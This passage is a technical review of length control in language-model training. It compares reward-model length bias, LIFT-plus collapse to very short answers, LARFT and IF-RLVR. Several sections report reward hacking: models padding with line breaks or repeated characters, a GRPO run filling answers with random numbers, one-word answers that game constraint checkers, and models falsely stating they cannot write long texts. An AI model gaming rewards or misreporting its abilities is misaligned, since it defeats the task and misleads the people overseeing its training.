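With LIFT-plus reward models, the gap rose and then fell, as it should. This is good evidence that they used the number, because the gap would have stayed constant if they had reacted only to the word "less". But it settled above or below its starting value, so the length instruction still affected the comparison when both answers complied. With reward models trained using Rc-RM, which compares one answer under two prompts, the gap did return to its starting value.

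Cai and colleagues conclude that LIFT-plus models overfit to length instructions and neglect the request, but two features of the test make this less certain. First, a reward model that counts words imprecisely could still mark down a 200-word answer under a limit of 210 or 220, which would keep the score gap too large. Second, when neither answer complies, a model can reasonably give some credit to the one that misses by less, so the starting gap need not reflect quality alone. However, neither point explains why Rc-RM models of the same size passed.

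The training data may explain the difference. LIFT's loose limits are 10 words above the longer answer, the same as the seventh step of this test. If the LIFT-plus models were trained only on tight limits, as seems likely from their length scores, their training data had no limits that both answers met. The test would then have measured the effect of leaving out the loose limits, and a reward model trained on LIFT's full mixture might have done better.

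### Newer reward models that penalise long answers

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models by curating their training data, and some of the resulting models favor short responses instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, where correctness is easy to check. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write many solutions to each problem and kept one correct solution and one incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution as a much wordier version, averaging 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the wordier version.

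| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution when it is concise | Prefers the correct solution when it is wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, has an extreme form of ordinary length bias. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was longer. The four newer models became less accurate when the correct solution was wordy, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell nearly to chance. A correct but wordy solution should score lower than a concise one, but still higher than a wrong one.

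The penalty does not extend to every kind of text. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the newer models' scores still rose with length (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). Those correlations pool answers to different prompts, some of which call for long answers. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the newer models' correlations averaged between −0.06 and 0.13, close to neutral.

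Fein and colleagues removed much of the penalty on wordy solutions without retraining. They found the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for wordy and concise solutions, and deleted that component before the model computed its score. AllenAI-Llama-8B then preferred the wordy correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, while its accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed. The length signal in these models seems largely separable from how they score correctness.

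Other corrections can create a bias toward short answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. The method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval answers pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it left all four newer reward models favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K, it left them favouring longer ones.

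A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs also poorly predicts what happens when another model trains against it. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions answered in free text, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same, so an evaluation that used only multiple-choice questions would have missed the loss.

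## Very short answers under an "or less" limit

Cai and colleagues also used LIFT-plus pairs to train the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Unlike a reward model, which only scores answers, these models write the answers a user would receive. On AlpacaEval-LI, where the upper limits average 180 words, the worst of the four wrote about seven words per answer.

### Length Acc and Length Win Ratio

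The results use two measures. Length Acc is the share of answers within the limit, or one minus LIFT's violation rate. Length Win Ratio is the share of answers that GPT-4o judges better than the starting model's answer under the same length instruction. For an Instruct version, the starting model is the one its developer released. For a base version, it is the base model after a first round of training on example answers.

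GPT-4o can also rate two answers as equal, and a tie does not count as a win, so a model exactly as good as its starting point would score below 50%. If three pairs in ten were ties, it would score 35%. Unlike in LIFT's own evaluation, an answer that breaks the limit does not automatically lose. After ordinary DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base met only 5.74% of the limits but still won 34.04% of its comparisons.

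These rules are fair to short answers. The judge's prompt lists conciseness as a criterion, which should help a brief answer. The starting model has the same limit, so its answers also suffer any unavoidable loss of content. Such losses do occur. In LIFEBench, the most common pattern Zhang and colleagues found was poor quality under very short length constraints and the best quality at around 512 or 1,024 words.

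### What LIFT-plus did to the answers

The table compares LIFT-plus with ordinary DPO, which used the original preference pairs alone.

| Model | Training | Length Acc | Average words | Length Win Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | DPO | 5.74% | 544.47 | 34.04% |
| | LIFT-plus | 86.78% | 106.87 | 1.37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | 89.65% | 136.75 | 32.17% |
| | LIFT-plus | 100% | 23.56 | 2.99% |
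| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | DPO | 13.59% | 424.47 | 35.41% |
| | LIFT-plus | 98.75% | 6.62 | 0.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 87.66% | 150.43 | 43.89% |
| | LIFT-plus | 100% | 35.01 | 1.00% |

Compliance rose in all four models, but they won almost no comparisons. A win ratio of 0.25% on 802 prompts is two answers. Ordinary DPO won about a third of its comparisons or more, so DPO itself did not cause the drop. Length instructions in the training data don't explain it alone either, because Rc-DPO also trains on them and its models did not collapse.

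Some of the losses may reflect the judge's preference for detail. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a judge's win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information, which grows with length. A correct one-line answer to a factual question could lose to a longer one on information mass alone. But AlpacaEval also includes brainstorming and writing tasks, for which seven words are rarely enough.

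Cai and colleagues' appendix on short bias includes a histogram of answer lengths for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but no sample answers. Every answer was under 100 words, and 90% had 64 words or fewer. The whole range of lengths had shifted far below the average limit, so the average of 35 words does not come from a mixture of one-word replies and full-length ones.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the models disregarded both the request and the number in the limit. The win ratios are good evidence that the models responded poorly to the request. The evidence that they ignored the number is weaker, because a histogram does not show whether answers were longer under looser limits. Changing the limit while keeping the request fixed would test this directly, as Yuan and colleagues did for LIFT in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*.

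LIFT-plus apparently damaged Qwen2.5-7B-Base's writing as well as shortening it. The model's answers averaged 107 words but won only 11 of 802 comparisons. Most of the answers may have been much shorter than that average. The model exceeded 106 of the 802 limits, and if those answers averaged 544 words, as its answers did after ordinary DPO, the other 696 averaged only about 40. But the answers that exceeded their limits also did badly. With only 11 wins in total, at least 95 of those 106 answers failed to win. Unless most of their limits were very tight, they had enough words to be useful and must have been poor for some other reason.

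### Why a model aims below the limit

Some shortening is sensible for any writer that cannot count exactly. Assume that a model's answers vary around the length it aims for, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 words. If it aims for $\mu$ words under a 180-word limit, the chance that an answer complies is

$$P(\text{comply})=\Phi\left(\frac{180-\mu}{30}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Aiming for 170 words leaves a margin of a third of a standard deviation, and 63% of answers comply. Aiming for 120 leaves two standard deviations, and 98% comply.

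The last column of the next table adds a crude value for content. An answer within the limit earns one point for each word the model aimed for, and an answer over the limit earns nothing.

| Words aimed for | Answers that comply | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 63% | 107 |
| 150 | 84% | 126 |
| 120 | 98% | 117 |
| 90 | 99.9% | 90 |
| 7 | Nearly 100% | 7 |

If only compliance counts, a shorter target is always better, but the gain soon becomes tiny. Aiming for 120 words instead of 170 adds 35 percentage points of compliance, while aiming for 7 instead of 90 adds about 0.1 points. If content has any comparable value, the best target under these assumptions is about 143 words.

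LIFT's published averages of 140 to 161 words, with 3 to 7% of answers over the limit, look like the result of a margin of this kind, but averages of 7, 24 and 35 words look too short for that. A model that aimed for 80 words with a spread of 30 would break fewer than one of the 802 limits on average, so even perfect compliance on this test would not require answers much shorter than 80 words.

The calculation fits reinforcement learning better than DPO, because in reinforcement learning a checker scores answers that the model has just written, including its miscounts, while DPO learns from a fixed set of answers. However, LIFT's tight-limit pairs have a margin built in. With answers of 150 and 250 words, the randomly drawn limit averages 200, 50 words above the preferred answer. A model could learn to leave a margin from these pairs, but they contain nothing close to a seven-word answer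 under a 180-word limit.

### From shorter answers to seven words

The shortcut in the preference data, which is to prefer the shorter answer whatever the request, probably supplies the rest.

DPO's loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers in a pair, so it can also fall while both become less likely. Suppose that training with LIFT's setting of $\beta=0.1$ lowers the log-likelihood of a 150-word preferred answer by 20 and that of a 250-word rejected answer by 60. The gap is then $0.1\times(60-20)=4$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02 even though the preferred answer has become far less likely. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and if the model has learned to favor short answers, many of those could be much shorter than anything in the data.

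This explanation fits the results, but Cai and colleagues do not report how likely the training answers became, so it remains a hypothesis. To test it, one could measure the likelihood of the preferred answers during training and the probability of stopping after the first few words.

A model trained on a dataset without the shortcut wrote descriptions that ran over the requested length range rather than under it. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) used 426 preference pairs to train this model, which has 32 billion parameters. The rejected description was too short in 71 pairs and too long in another 71. Across the whole set, preferred descriptions were on average only 0.056 words longer than rejected ones, so neither "shorter" nor "longer" was a reliable rule. The excess length is only weak support for the shortcut explanation, because the model had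 already exceeded the range in 744 of 800 outputs before this training.

### The same models with no length instruction

Cai and colleagues also gave the models AlpacaEval requests without a limit. They used the same judge and starting models as before, and call the share of wins on these requests the Quality Win Ratio.

| Model | Average words, DPO | Average words, LIFT-plus | Quality Win Ratio, DPO | Quality Win Ratio, LIFT-plus |
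|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 517.30 | 184.17 | 33.54% | 31.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 261.32 | 195.80 | 28.43% | 25.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 435.98 | 157.80 | 46.30% | 40.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 247.74 | 153.77 | 42.52% | 47.88% |

Without a length limit in the prompt, answers became shorter in every model, by 25 to 64%, but still averaged more than 150 words. The collapse to very short answers therefore depends on the length instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Base wrote 158 words without a limit and 7 with one, although nearly all the limits allowed much longer answers. A model would behave this way if it wrote as little as possible whenever the prompt opened with an "or less" sentence.

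The evidence on whether LIFT-plus also harms quality on these requests is mixed, although Cai and colleagues say it does. The win ratio fell in three models and rose by 5.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With about 800 requests, chance could explain a difference of up to roughly five points. Only the 6.2-point fall in Llama-3.1-8B-Base and the rise in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are larger than that. The rise may come partly from the judge's conciseness criterion, since that model's answers were 38% shorter than after ordinary DPO.

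LIFT's results on prompts without a length limit were also mixed, but its answers did not consistently get shorter. Yuan and colleagues found that LIFT's answers were longer than ordinary DPO's in both 70B models (up from 211 to 220 words and from 218 to 242) and shorter in both 8B models (down from 188 to 158 and from 308 to 285). Win rates rose slightly in the 70B models and fell in the 8B models, by 0.6 points in the base version and 3.1 in the Instruct version.

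### Why LIFT stayed healthy and LIFT-plus collapsed

The two papers use closely related methods but get nearly opposite results. Under the same limits, Llama3-8B-Base averaged 153 words after LIFT, while Llama-3.1-8B-Base averaged 7 after LIFT-plus. The experiments differ in many ways.

| | LIFT | LIFT-plus with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama2-70B, Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| OpenAssistant data | Same 3,200 examples for imitation and for preferences | Separate parts for imitation, preferences and testing |
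| Length instructions | "Or less" | "Or less" and "or more" |
| Loose limits | Half of the new pairs | Not specified, possibly none |
| Learning rate | Several tried, from 0.0000005 to 0.000005 | Recommended settings; 0.000001 for Rc-DPO |
| Choosing the final model | Early stopping on win rate | Not specified |
| Judge | GPT-4, without the length instruction | GPT-4o, with a conciseness criterion |

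The judges cannot have caused the difference in length, because a program counts the words. They also seem unlikely to have caused the low win ratios, since a criterion that rewards conciseness should have favored short answers.

The choice of models is not a convincing explanation either. Both papers include an 8B model from the Llama 3 family, and LIFT-plus collapsed in both the Llama and the Qwen models. LIFT's 70B models may be more robust than small ones, but its 8B models did not collapse either. Neither paper trains the same model with both methods, so the effect of using Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1 remains untested.

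The learning rate and the amount of training could matter in principle. Cai and colleagues say they ran competing methods with the settings recommended in those methods' papers, but they don't give the values for LIFT-plus. If they used their Rc-DPO settings, the learning rate would still be within the range that Yuan and colleagues searched. Rc-DPO trained for five passes through its data. LIFT's 70B models trained for at most 2,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about three and a half passes through 9,154 pairs, and its 8B models could train for up to 20 passes. Neither the learning rate nor the amount of training looks extreme, but values that suit LIFT's mixture might be too high for LIFT-plus.

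Splitting the data differently also seems unlikely to turn 150-word answers into seven-word ones, since both papers draw on OpenAssistant, but it could have some effect. LIFT first trained its models to imitate the same preferred answers it later used in the preference pairs. This may have kept their answers closer to full length, though neither paper tests it.

It is hard to predict how the added "or more" pairs affect "or less" answers. They reward longer answers, which might prevent a collapse, but they also encourage a model to react to the word "less" or "more" alone, which could make its answers extremely short or extremely long. The low violation rate that Yuan and colleagues report for lower limits does not show whether such pairs are harmless. Comparing LIFT-plus with and without those pairs would settle this, but Cai and colleagues do not include that comparison for their answering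 models.

Early stopping may account for part of the disagreement, since Yuan and colleagues would have rejected any saved version that wrote seven-word answers. LIFT might therefore collapse if training continued, though evidently not at once, because each of the four models had at least one usable saved version. Neither paper shows how the average answer length changed between saved versions.

The leading explanation is that LIFT-plus may have had no pairs with loose limits, which are the only "or less" pairs that a longer answer can win. Some of its reward-model scores suggest that it used only reversed pairs with tight limits. If every pair was reversed, that could also help explain why even Qwen2.5-7B-Base's long answers lost, although the less-liked answers in OpenAssistant were mostly decent. This explanation accounts for more of the results than the others do, but it relies on an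 inference about which pairs Cai and colleagues used.

Other work confirms that training on lengths need not ruin answers. In *Controlled Diversity* (2025), two models trained to meet length targets came much closer to them than the original model did. One model's answers were also as similar in meaning to a set of reference answers as the original's were. But similarity is a coarse measure of quality, and a length target rules out the very short answers that an upper limit allows.

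To separate the main possible causes, researchers could run a small experiment that trains Llama-3.1-8B-Base on four mixtures, with and without loose limits and with and without "or more" pairs, and records the average answer length every 200 steps. If length collapsed only on the mixtures without loose limits, the cause would be how LIFT-plus selected its pairs. If it collapsed on all four late in training, early stopping would explain why LIFT avoided the problem.

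## Padded answers under an "or more" limit, and training on exact targets

The LIFT-plus models that wrote far too little under "or less" limits tended to write too much under "or more" limits. Cai and colleagues tested them on the lower-limit version of AlpacaEval-LI, where the limits again average 180 words. Here, Length Acc is the share of answers that reach the limit. The table also includes Rc-DPO, which trains on one answer under two prompts.

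| Model | Training | Length Acc | Average words | Length Win Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | DPO | 99.75% | 680.84 | 27.93% |
| | LIFT-plus | 99.88% | 550.27 | 5.86% |
| | Rc-DPO | 99.88% | 319.05 | 45.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DPO | 84.29% | 249.99 | 35.79% |
| | LIFT-plus | 99.88% | 303.16 | 26.48% |
| | Rc-DPO | 100% | 263.30 | 60.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | DPO | 89.03% | 448.77 | 36.03% |
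| | LIFT-plus | 99.75% | 664.20 | 9.73% |
| | Rc-DPO | 97.51% | 429.69 | 45.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 98.25% | 279.04 | 45.14% |
| | LIFT-plus | 99.88% | 413.42 | 33.67% |
| | Rc-DPO | 99.88% | 279.56 | 59.85% |

Only five of the 3,208 LIFT-plus answers fell short of their limits, but LIFT-plus's win ratios were 26 to 40 points below Rc-DPO's. The gap between LIFT-plus and ordinary DPO, which shows the effect of adding the length-instructed pairs, was 22 and 26 points for the base models and 9 and 11 for the Instruct models.

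Cai and colleagues blame redundant text. They write that the base models' answers grew to more than 600 words, while the Instruct models mostly stayed between 200 and 400. Over-generation reasonably describes the two Llama models, whose answers were 48% longer than after ordinary DPO. It doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, whose answers won about a fifth as often as after ordinary DPO even though they were 131 words shorter, averaging 550. Something besides length must have made those answers worse, as apparently happened when the same model exceeded its upper limits. A measure of repetition would help distinguish padding from generally poor writing, but Cai and colleagues don't report one.

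### Passing a lower limit without reading it

High compliance with these lower limits proves little, because ordinary models already write more than the limits require. After ordinary DPO, the four models averaged between 248 and 517 words with no length instruction, so they would probably have met a limit of "180 words or more" without being given it. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Base went from 436 words to 449, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 261 to 250.

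Comparing the upper-limit and lower-limit tests is a better way to tell whether a model uses the instruction. Each request has the same number in both tests. If a model's answer lengths did not depend on the instruction, nearly every answer would pass one test and fail the other, so the two compliance rates would add up to about 100%. After ordinary DPO, they add up to 103% for Llama-3.1-8B-Base and 105% for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The Qwen base model therefore made almost no use of the lower limits, even though it met 99.75% of them. The Instruct models reached 174% and 186%, mainly because they wrote much shorter answers under upper limits.

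The LIFT-plus models scored between 187% and 200%, so they clearly reacted to the instruction. But a model that reacted only to the word "less" or "more" could also score 200%. After LIFT-plus, Llama-3.1-8B-Base averaged 7 words under "or less", 158 with no limit and 664 under "or more", even though both kinds of limit used the same numbers.

### Missing text and extra text

Over-generation can miss a sensible length by far more words than short bias can. Under an upper limit of 180 words, an answer can be at most 180 words too short. Under a lower limit of 180 words, with an output cap of 4,000, an answer could run 3,820 words past the limit.

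Padding an answer often does less harm than shortening it, even when the length error is larger, because shortening removes content. If a 664-word answer contains a good 180-word explanation, 27% of the text is useful and a patient reader can find it, whereas a seven-word answer is too short to include one. The win ratios are consistent with this. After LIFT-plus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 270 of 802 comparisons under lower limits and 8 under upper limits, and the other three models also did better under lower limits, even though the judge's criteria included conciseness.

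Padding can also replace the content entirely. *Chart-RVR* (2025) describes training models to reason about charts, with a reward for reasoning that passed a minimum length. In some cases the models filled the extra space with line breaks or repeated characters. Reward hacking of this kind usually appeared early and could cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered. The researchers responded by giving half the reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold, so that answers would lengthen gradually. This makes a sudden jump to filler less attractive, but the reward still counts a line break as much as a word. (Rewards based on how predictable a text is can encourage repetition too, for a different reason.)

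### LIFEBench and its length scores

An exact target rules out very short and very long answers, but not empty content. LIFEBench is the broadest test of exact targets, and it also covers upper and lower limits. Zhang and colleagues built it from 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long texts to summarise. They combined each request with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and all three kinds of limit, for 10,800 cases. For Chinese, they count characters instead of words.

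The benchmark has two measures. Length Deviation is the miss as a share of the stated length,

$$LD=\frac{L_{\text{output}}-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}},$$

so a 90-word answer to a 180-word target has a deviation of −50%. Deviations in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and one enormous answer can dominate it. Length Score avoids both problems by converting each deviation to a number between 0 and 100. For exact targets it is

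$$LS=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD<0\\ 100\,e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

For upper and lower limits, any answer that complies scores 100, and the same formula applies to the rest. With a stated length of 180 words, the scores are as follows:

| Length of answer | Exact target | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.7 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 90 words | 8.2 | 100 | 8.2 |
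| 171 words | 77.9 | 100 | 77.9 |
| 189 words | 90.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 360 words | 13.5 | 13.5 | 100 |
| 2,000 words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

The formula penalises missing text more than extra text because, Zhang and colleagues reason, a user can delete the excess. Short bias under an upper limit and over-generation under a lower limit both get the full score.

### Falling short of long targets

Models follow short lengths reasonably well but fall far short of long ones. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored more than 40 on exact targets. A minimum length is easy to meet only while it is below what a model would write anyway. For every minimum up to 512 words, 23 of the 26 models scored above 90, but at 8,192 words, 18 scored below 40.

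Zhang and colleagues also asked for at least 32,768 words, or roughly as many as a model's output cap allowed if that was fewer. Even among each model's longest tenth of answers, only seven models consistently reached the requested length. The researchers had removed answers with repeated content by hand, so a model could not reach the target by repeating text. Some models stopped early or falsely stated that they could not write that much. Miscounting probably contributed, since models overestimated the length of their long texts in the paper's examples.

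Most models therefore write too little, rather than too much, when a user wants a very long text. This gives developers a reason to reward length in training, and padding is the easiest way to earn that reward.

The 26 models date from early 2025 or before, and the 2026 results that use LIFEBench are hard to compare with the original ones. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a version that counts tokens. GPT-4o scored 35.5 on exact targets, 77.9 on upper limits and 98.5 on lower limits in that version, compared with 49.1, 97.0 and 72.6 in the original. Because the unit changed, these differences don't reliably show progress or decline.

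Their method leaves the answering model unchanged. At each token, a second model estimates how much text is still to come, and that estimate guides the choice of the next token. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on exact targets from 30.9 to 64.8. On GSM8K, with solutions of about 200 tokens, the model solved about 63% of problems with this steering, compared with 6% under a hard token budget.

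### Training on exact targets with LARFT

Training can also reward a model for hitting a length target, which brings back the risk of padding. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers whose length fell within a range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. They warn that a model can easily reach such a length by writing nearly identical paragraphs, and added a penalty for overlap in meaning and a separate reward for good writing.

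Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (LARFT), which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, introduced, relies on a length reward and tries to improve the model's counting. For an answer $y$ and a target of $c$ words, the reward is

$$R(y,c)=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\text{len}(y)-c|}{c}\right).$$

With a target of 180 words, an answer of 171 words scores 0.95, one of 90 words scores 0.5, and one of 360 words or more scores zero. A pass-or-fail checker would give all three zero. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from near misses even when no answer is exactly right. But 180 words of nonsense would still score 1. Training partly guards against this by discarding answers with excessive repetition, such as loops of the same phrase. This catches crude padding but would probably miss a paragraph that restates the previous one in new words.

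The second part of LARFT reuses the model's answers as counting exercises. Suppose the model writes 140 words for a 180-word target. A program counts the words exactly, and LARFT adds an instruction to count them after the answer and trains the model to reply "140". Even an answer that misses its target therefore supplies a correct counting example, with no human labelling. The counting exercises have the most weight early in training and none by the end.

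Training only on the counting exercises barely changed the models' length scores. Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8. But when the researchers then applied the length reward, models already trained on counting scored 3.9 points higher on average than models that were not.

The full method combines both kinds of training from the start. The training data had 8,732 prompts with exact targets between 10 and 4,000 words. The next table compares the original models, models trained on the length reward alone, and models trained with LARFT. The length scores come from LIFEBench but cover only targets below 4,000 words, so they are not comparable with the benchmark's published averages. The quality scores are the language model DeepSeek-V3's ratings of answers to long writing tasks.

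| Model | Length score: original | Length reward alone | LARFT | Quality: original | Length reward alone | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

LARFT's evaluation covers general ability and answer quality, which the judge rated on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, depth and reading experience. With the length reward alone, quality fell in three of the four models, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. With LARFT, it rose in three and fell by half a point in the other. These changes are small compared with the collapse under LIFT-plus, which suggests that a model can learn to meet exact targets while still answering the request.

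Some of LARFT's gain in quality may come from longer answers. Models usually fall short of long targets, so better compliance probably made many answers longer, and a judge that rates depth may reward that. Training with the length reward alone also moved answers closer to their targets, but three models still received lower ratings, which is more worrying if the judge favors longer answers. The quality evidence is weaker for short texts, where the researchers used ROUGE-L. This metric measures how much of a reference text's wording reappears in the answer in the same order, so it can fail to penalize an answer that uses the expected words badly.

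LARFT lowered scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 1.45 points. Zhang, Du and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on GSM8K, yet they describe the losses on that benchmark and two others as negligible, with a largest drop of 2.02 points. Training with the length reward alone lowered the model's GSM8K score by about as much, and it also cut its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 85.9% to 73.4%. With LARFT, the IFEval score fell by only 4.5 points. Training on one kind of checkable instruction can evidently make a model worse at following others.

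### A 20-character target that ended in random numbers

A length reward can also fail without teaching the model to hit the target at all. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes training the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward depended only on the number of characters in the answer:

$$r(y)=-\,|20-\text{len}(y)|.$$

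A 20-character answer gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. The model wrote eight answers to each post, of up to 256 tokens each. It was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers on every prompt before it had seen 1% of the data.

Mukherjee reports that each collapsed answer was 256 characters long, which earns a reward of −236. All eight answers then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the drift penalty still affected training. The penalty reduced the drift but did not restore useful answers.

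Mukherjee calls this reward hacking, but the final answers scored very badly on the reward as written. An empty answer would have scored −20, and an ordinary 100-character summary −80. "Training collapse" is a better name for the end result, although gaming may have started it. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so 256 tokens of prose would be about 1,000 characters long and score about −980. If early answers were hitting the cap, switching from words to single digits would have cut the character count even if the model never learned when to stop. GRPO would have reinforced that switch, because an answer only has to score better than the others in its group. Mukherjee does not test this explanation, but it would explain why the model produced numbers.

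The suggested remedies include a larger model, a lower output cap, a stronger drift penalty and a language model that penalises incoherent text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, likewise attributes repetitive text to a reward for surface features combined with a weak drift penalty. It recommends a penalty coefficient of at least 0.005; Mukherjee used 0.001.

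However, a weak penalty cannot be a sufficient cause. LARFT also used a penalty of 0.001, and Wu and colleagues used none, yet both produced models that learned to control length and still wrote usable text. Both used larger models than Mukherjee's run and, unlike that run, acted directly against repetition. A single run cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

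## Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker

Developers rarely train a model on word limits alone. A single training run often mixes dozens of constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding exclamation marks, repeating a keyword three times or putting every word in square brackets. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used method for this kind of training, which they call IF-RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for instruction following).

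IF-RLVR mixes so many constraints that its results cannot isolate the effect of a length limit. They are relevant here because training on a single limit with a checker also bases the reward on the constraint and not on the request.

### From a list of constraints to a reward

The training constraints come from two sets. One is the 25 templates of IFEval, an older benchmark, and the other is IFTrain, a set of 29 that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote. They kept another 58 out of training for a new benchmark, IFBench, which tests whether a model can follow constraints it has not practised. Training then repeats five steps:

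1. Take a request from a public collection of training examples and append between one and about six constraints, avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. Have the model write a group of answers to the full prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16.
3. Run the checker for each constraint on every answer.
4. Add up the passes to get each answer's reward.
5. Update the model on these rewards with GRPO.

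With $v_i$ equal to 1 if the answer passes check $i$ and 0 if it fails, the reward in step 4 is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i,$$

where $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight for each constraint. If these are all 1, the sum is $n$ times the share of constraints passed, which is the reward that Yoon and colleagues use. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so the sum and the share give the same advantages.

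Suppose the request "Explain how vaccines protect a community" comes with three constraints: include the word "shield", use no exclamation marks, and use no word more than four times. A good 150-word explanation will probably use "the" too often and pass only two of the three checks. The one-word answer "Shield" passes all three. In a group split equally between these two answers, "Shield" gets an advantage of +1 and the explanation gets −1. An explanation that stayed within the repetition limit would also earn the full reward, but it is much harder to write.

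Three of the IFTrain constraints tell the model not to carry out the request. One asks it to repeat the request word for word and adds "do not answer the actual request". Such prompts could make it easier for the model to learn to neglect requests, but Pyatkin and colleagues do not test training without them.

IF-RLVR raises compliance substantially. Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with DPO, rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Its score on IFEval's length constraints alone rose from 68.6% to 89.3%. In a separate comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checkers to build preference pairs for DPO. The resulting model scored 79.7% on IFEval, compared with 89.7% for the model trained with GRPO.

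The Tülu model became worse at ordinary requests after training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adds no constraints, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. LIFT-plus, by contrast, produced very short answers only when the prompt contained a length instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well the model's answers on IFEval and IFBench served the requests with the constraints removed, and the ratings on both benchmarks were lower after training.

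### The term that the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward omits. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. The probability of an answer given both the request and the constraints is

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid y,x)}{p(c\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the most probable answer is the one that maximises

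$$\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term measures how likely the answer is to meet the constraints, and the second measures how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request alone. The IF-RLVR reward uses the checker in place of the first term but has no substitute for the second.

When a program can determine whether an answer complies, $p(c\mid y,x)$ is 1 or 0, so its logarithm is 0 or minus infinity. The first term therefore excludes every answer that fails and is 0 for all the others. Only the second term can distinguish "Shield" from an explanation that also meets all three constraints.

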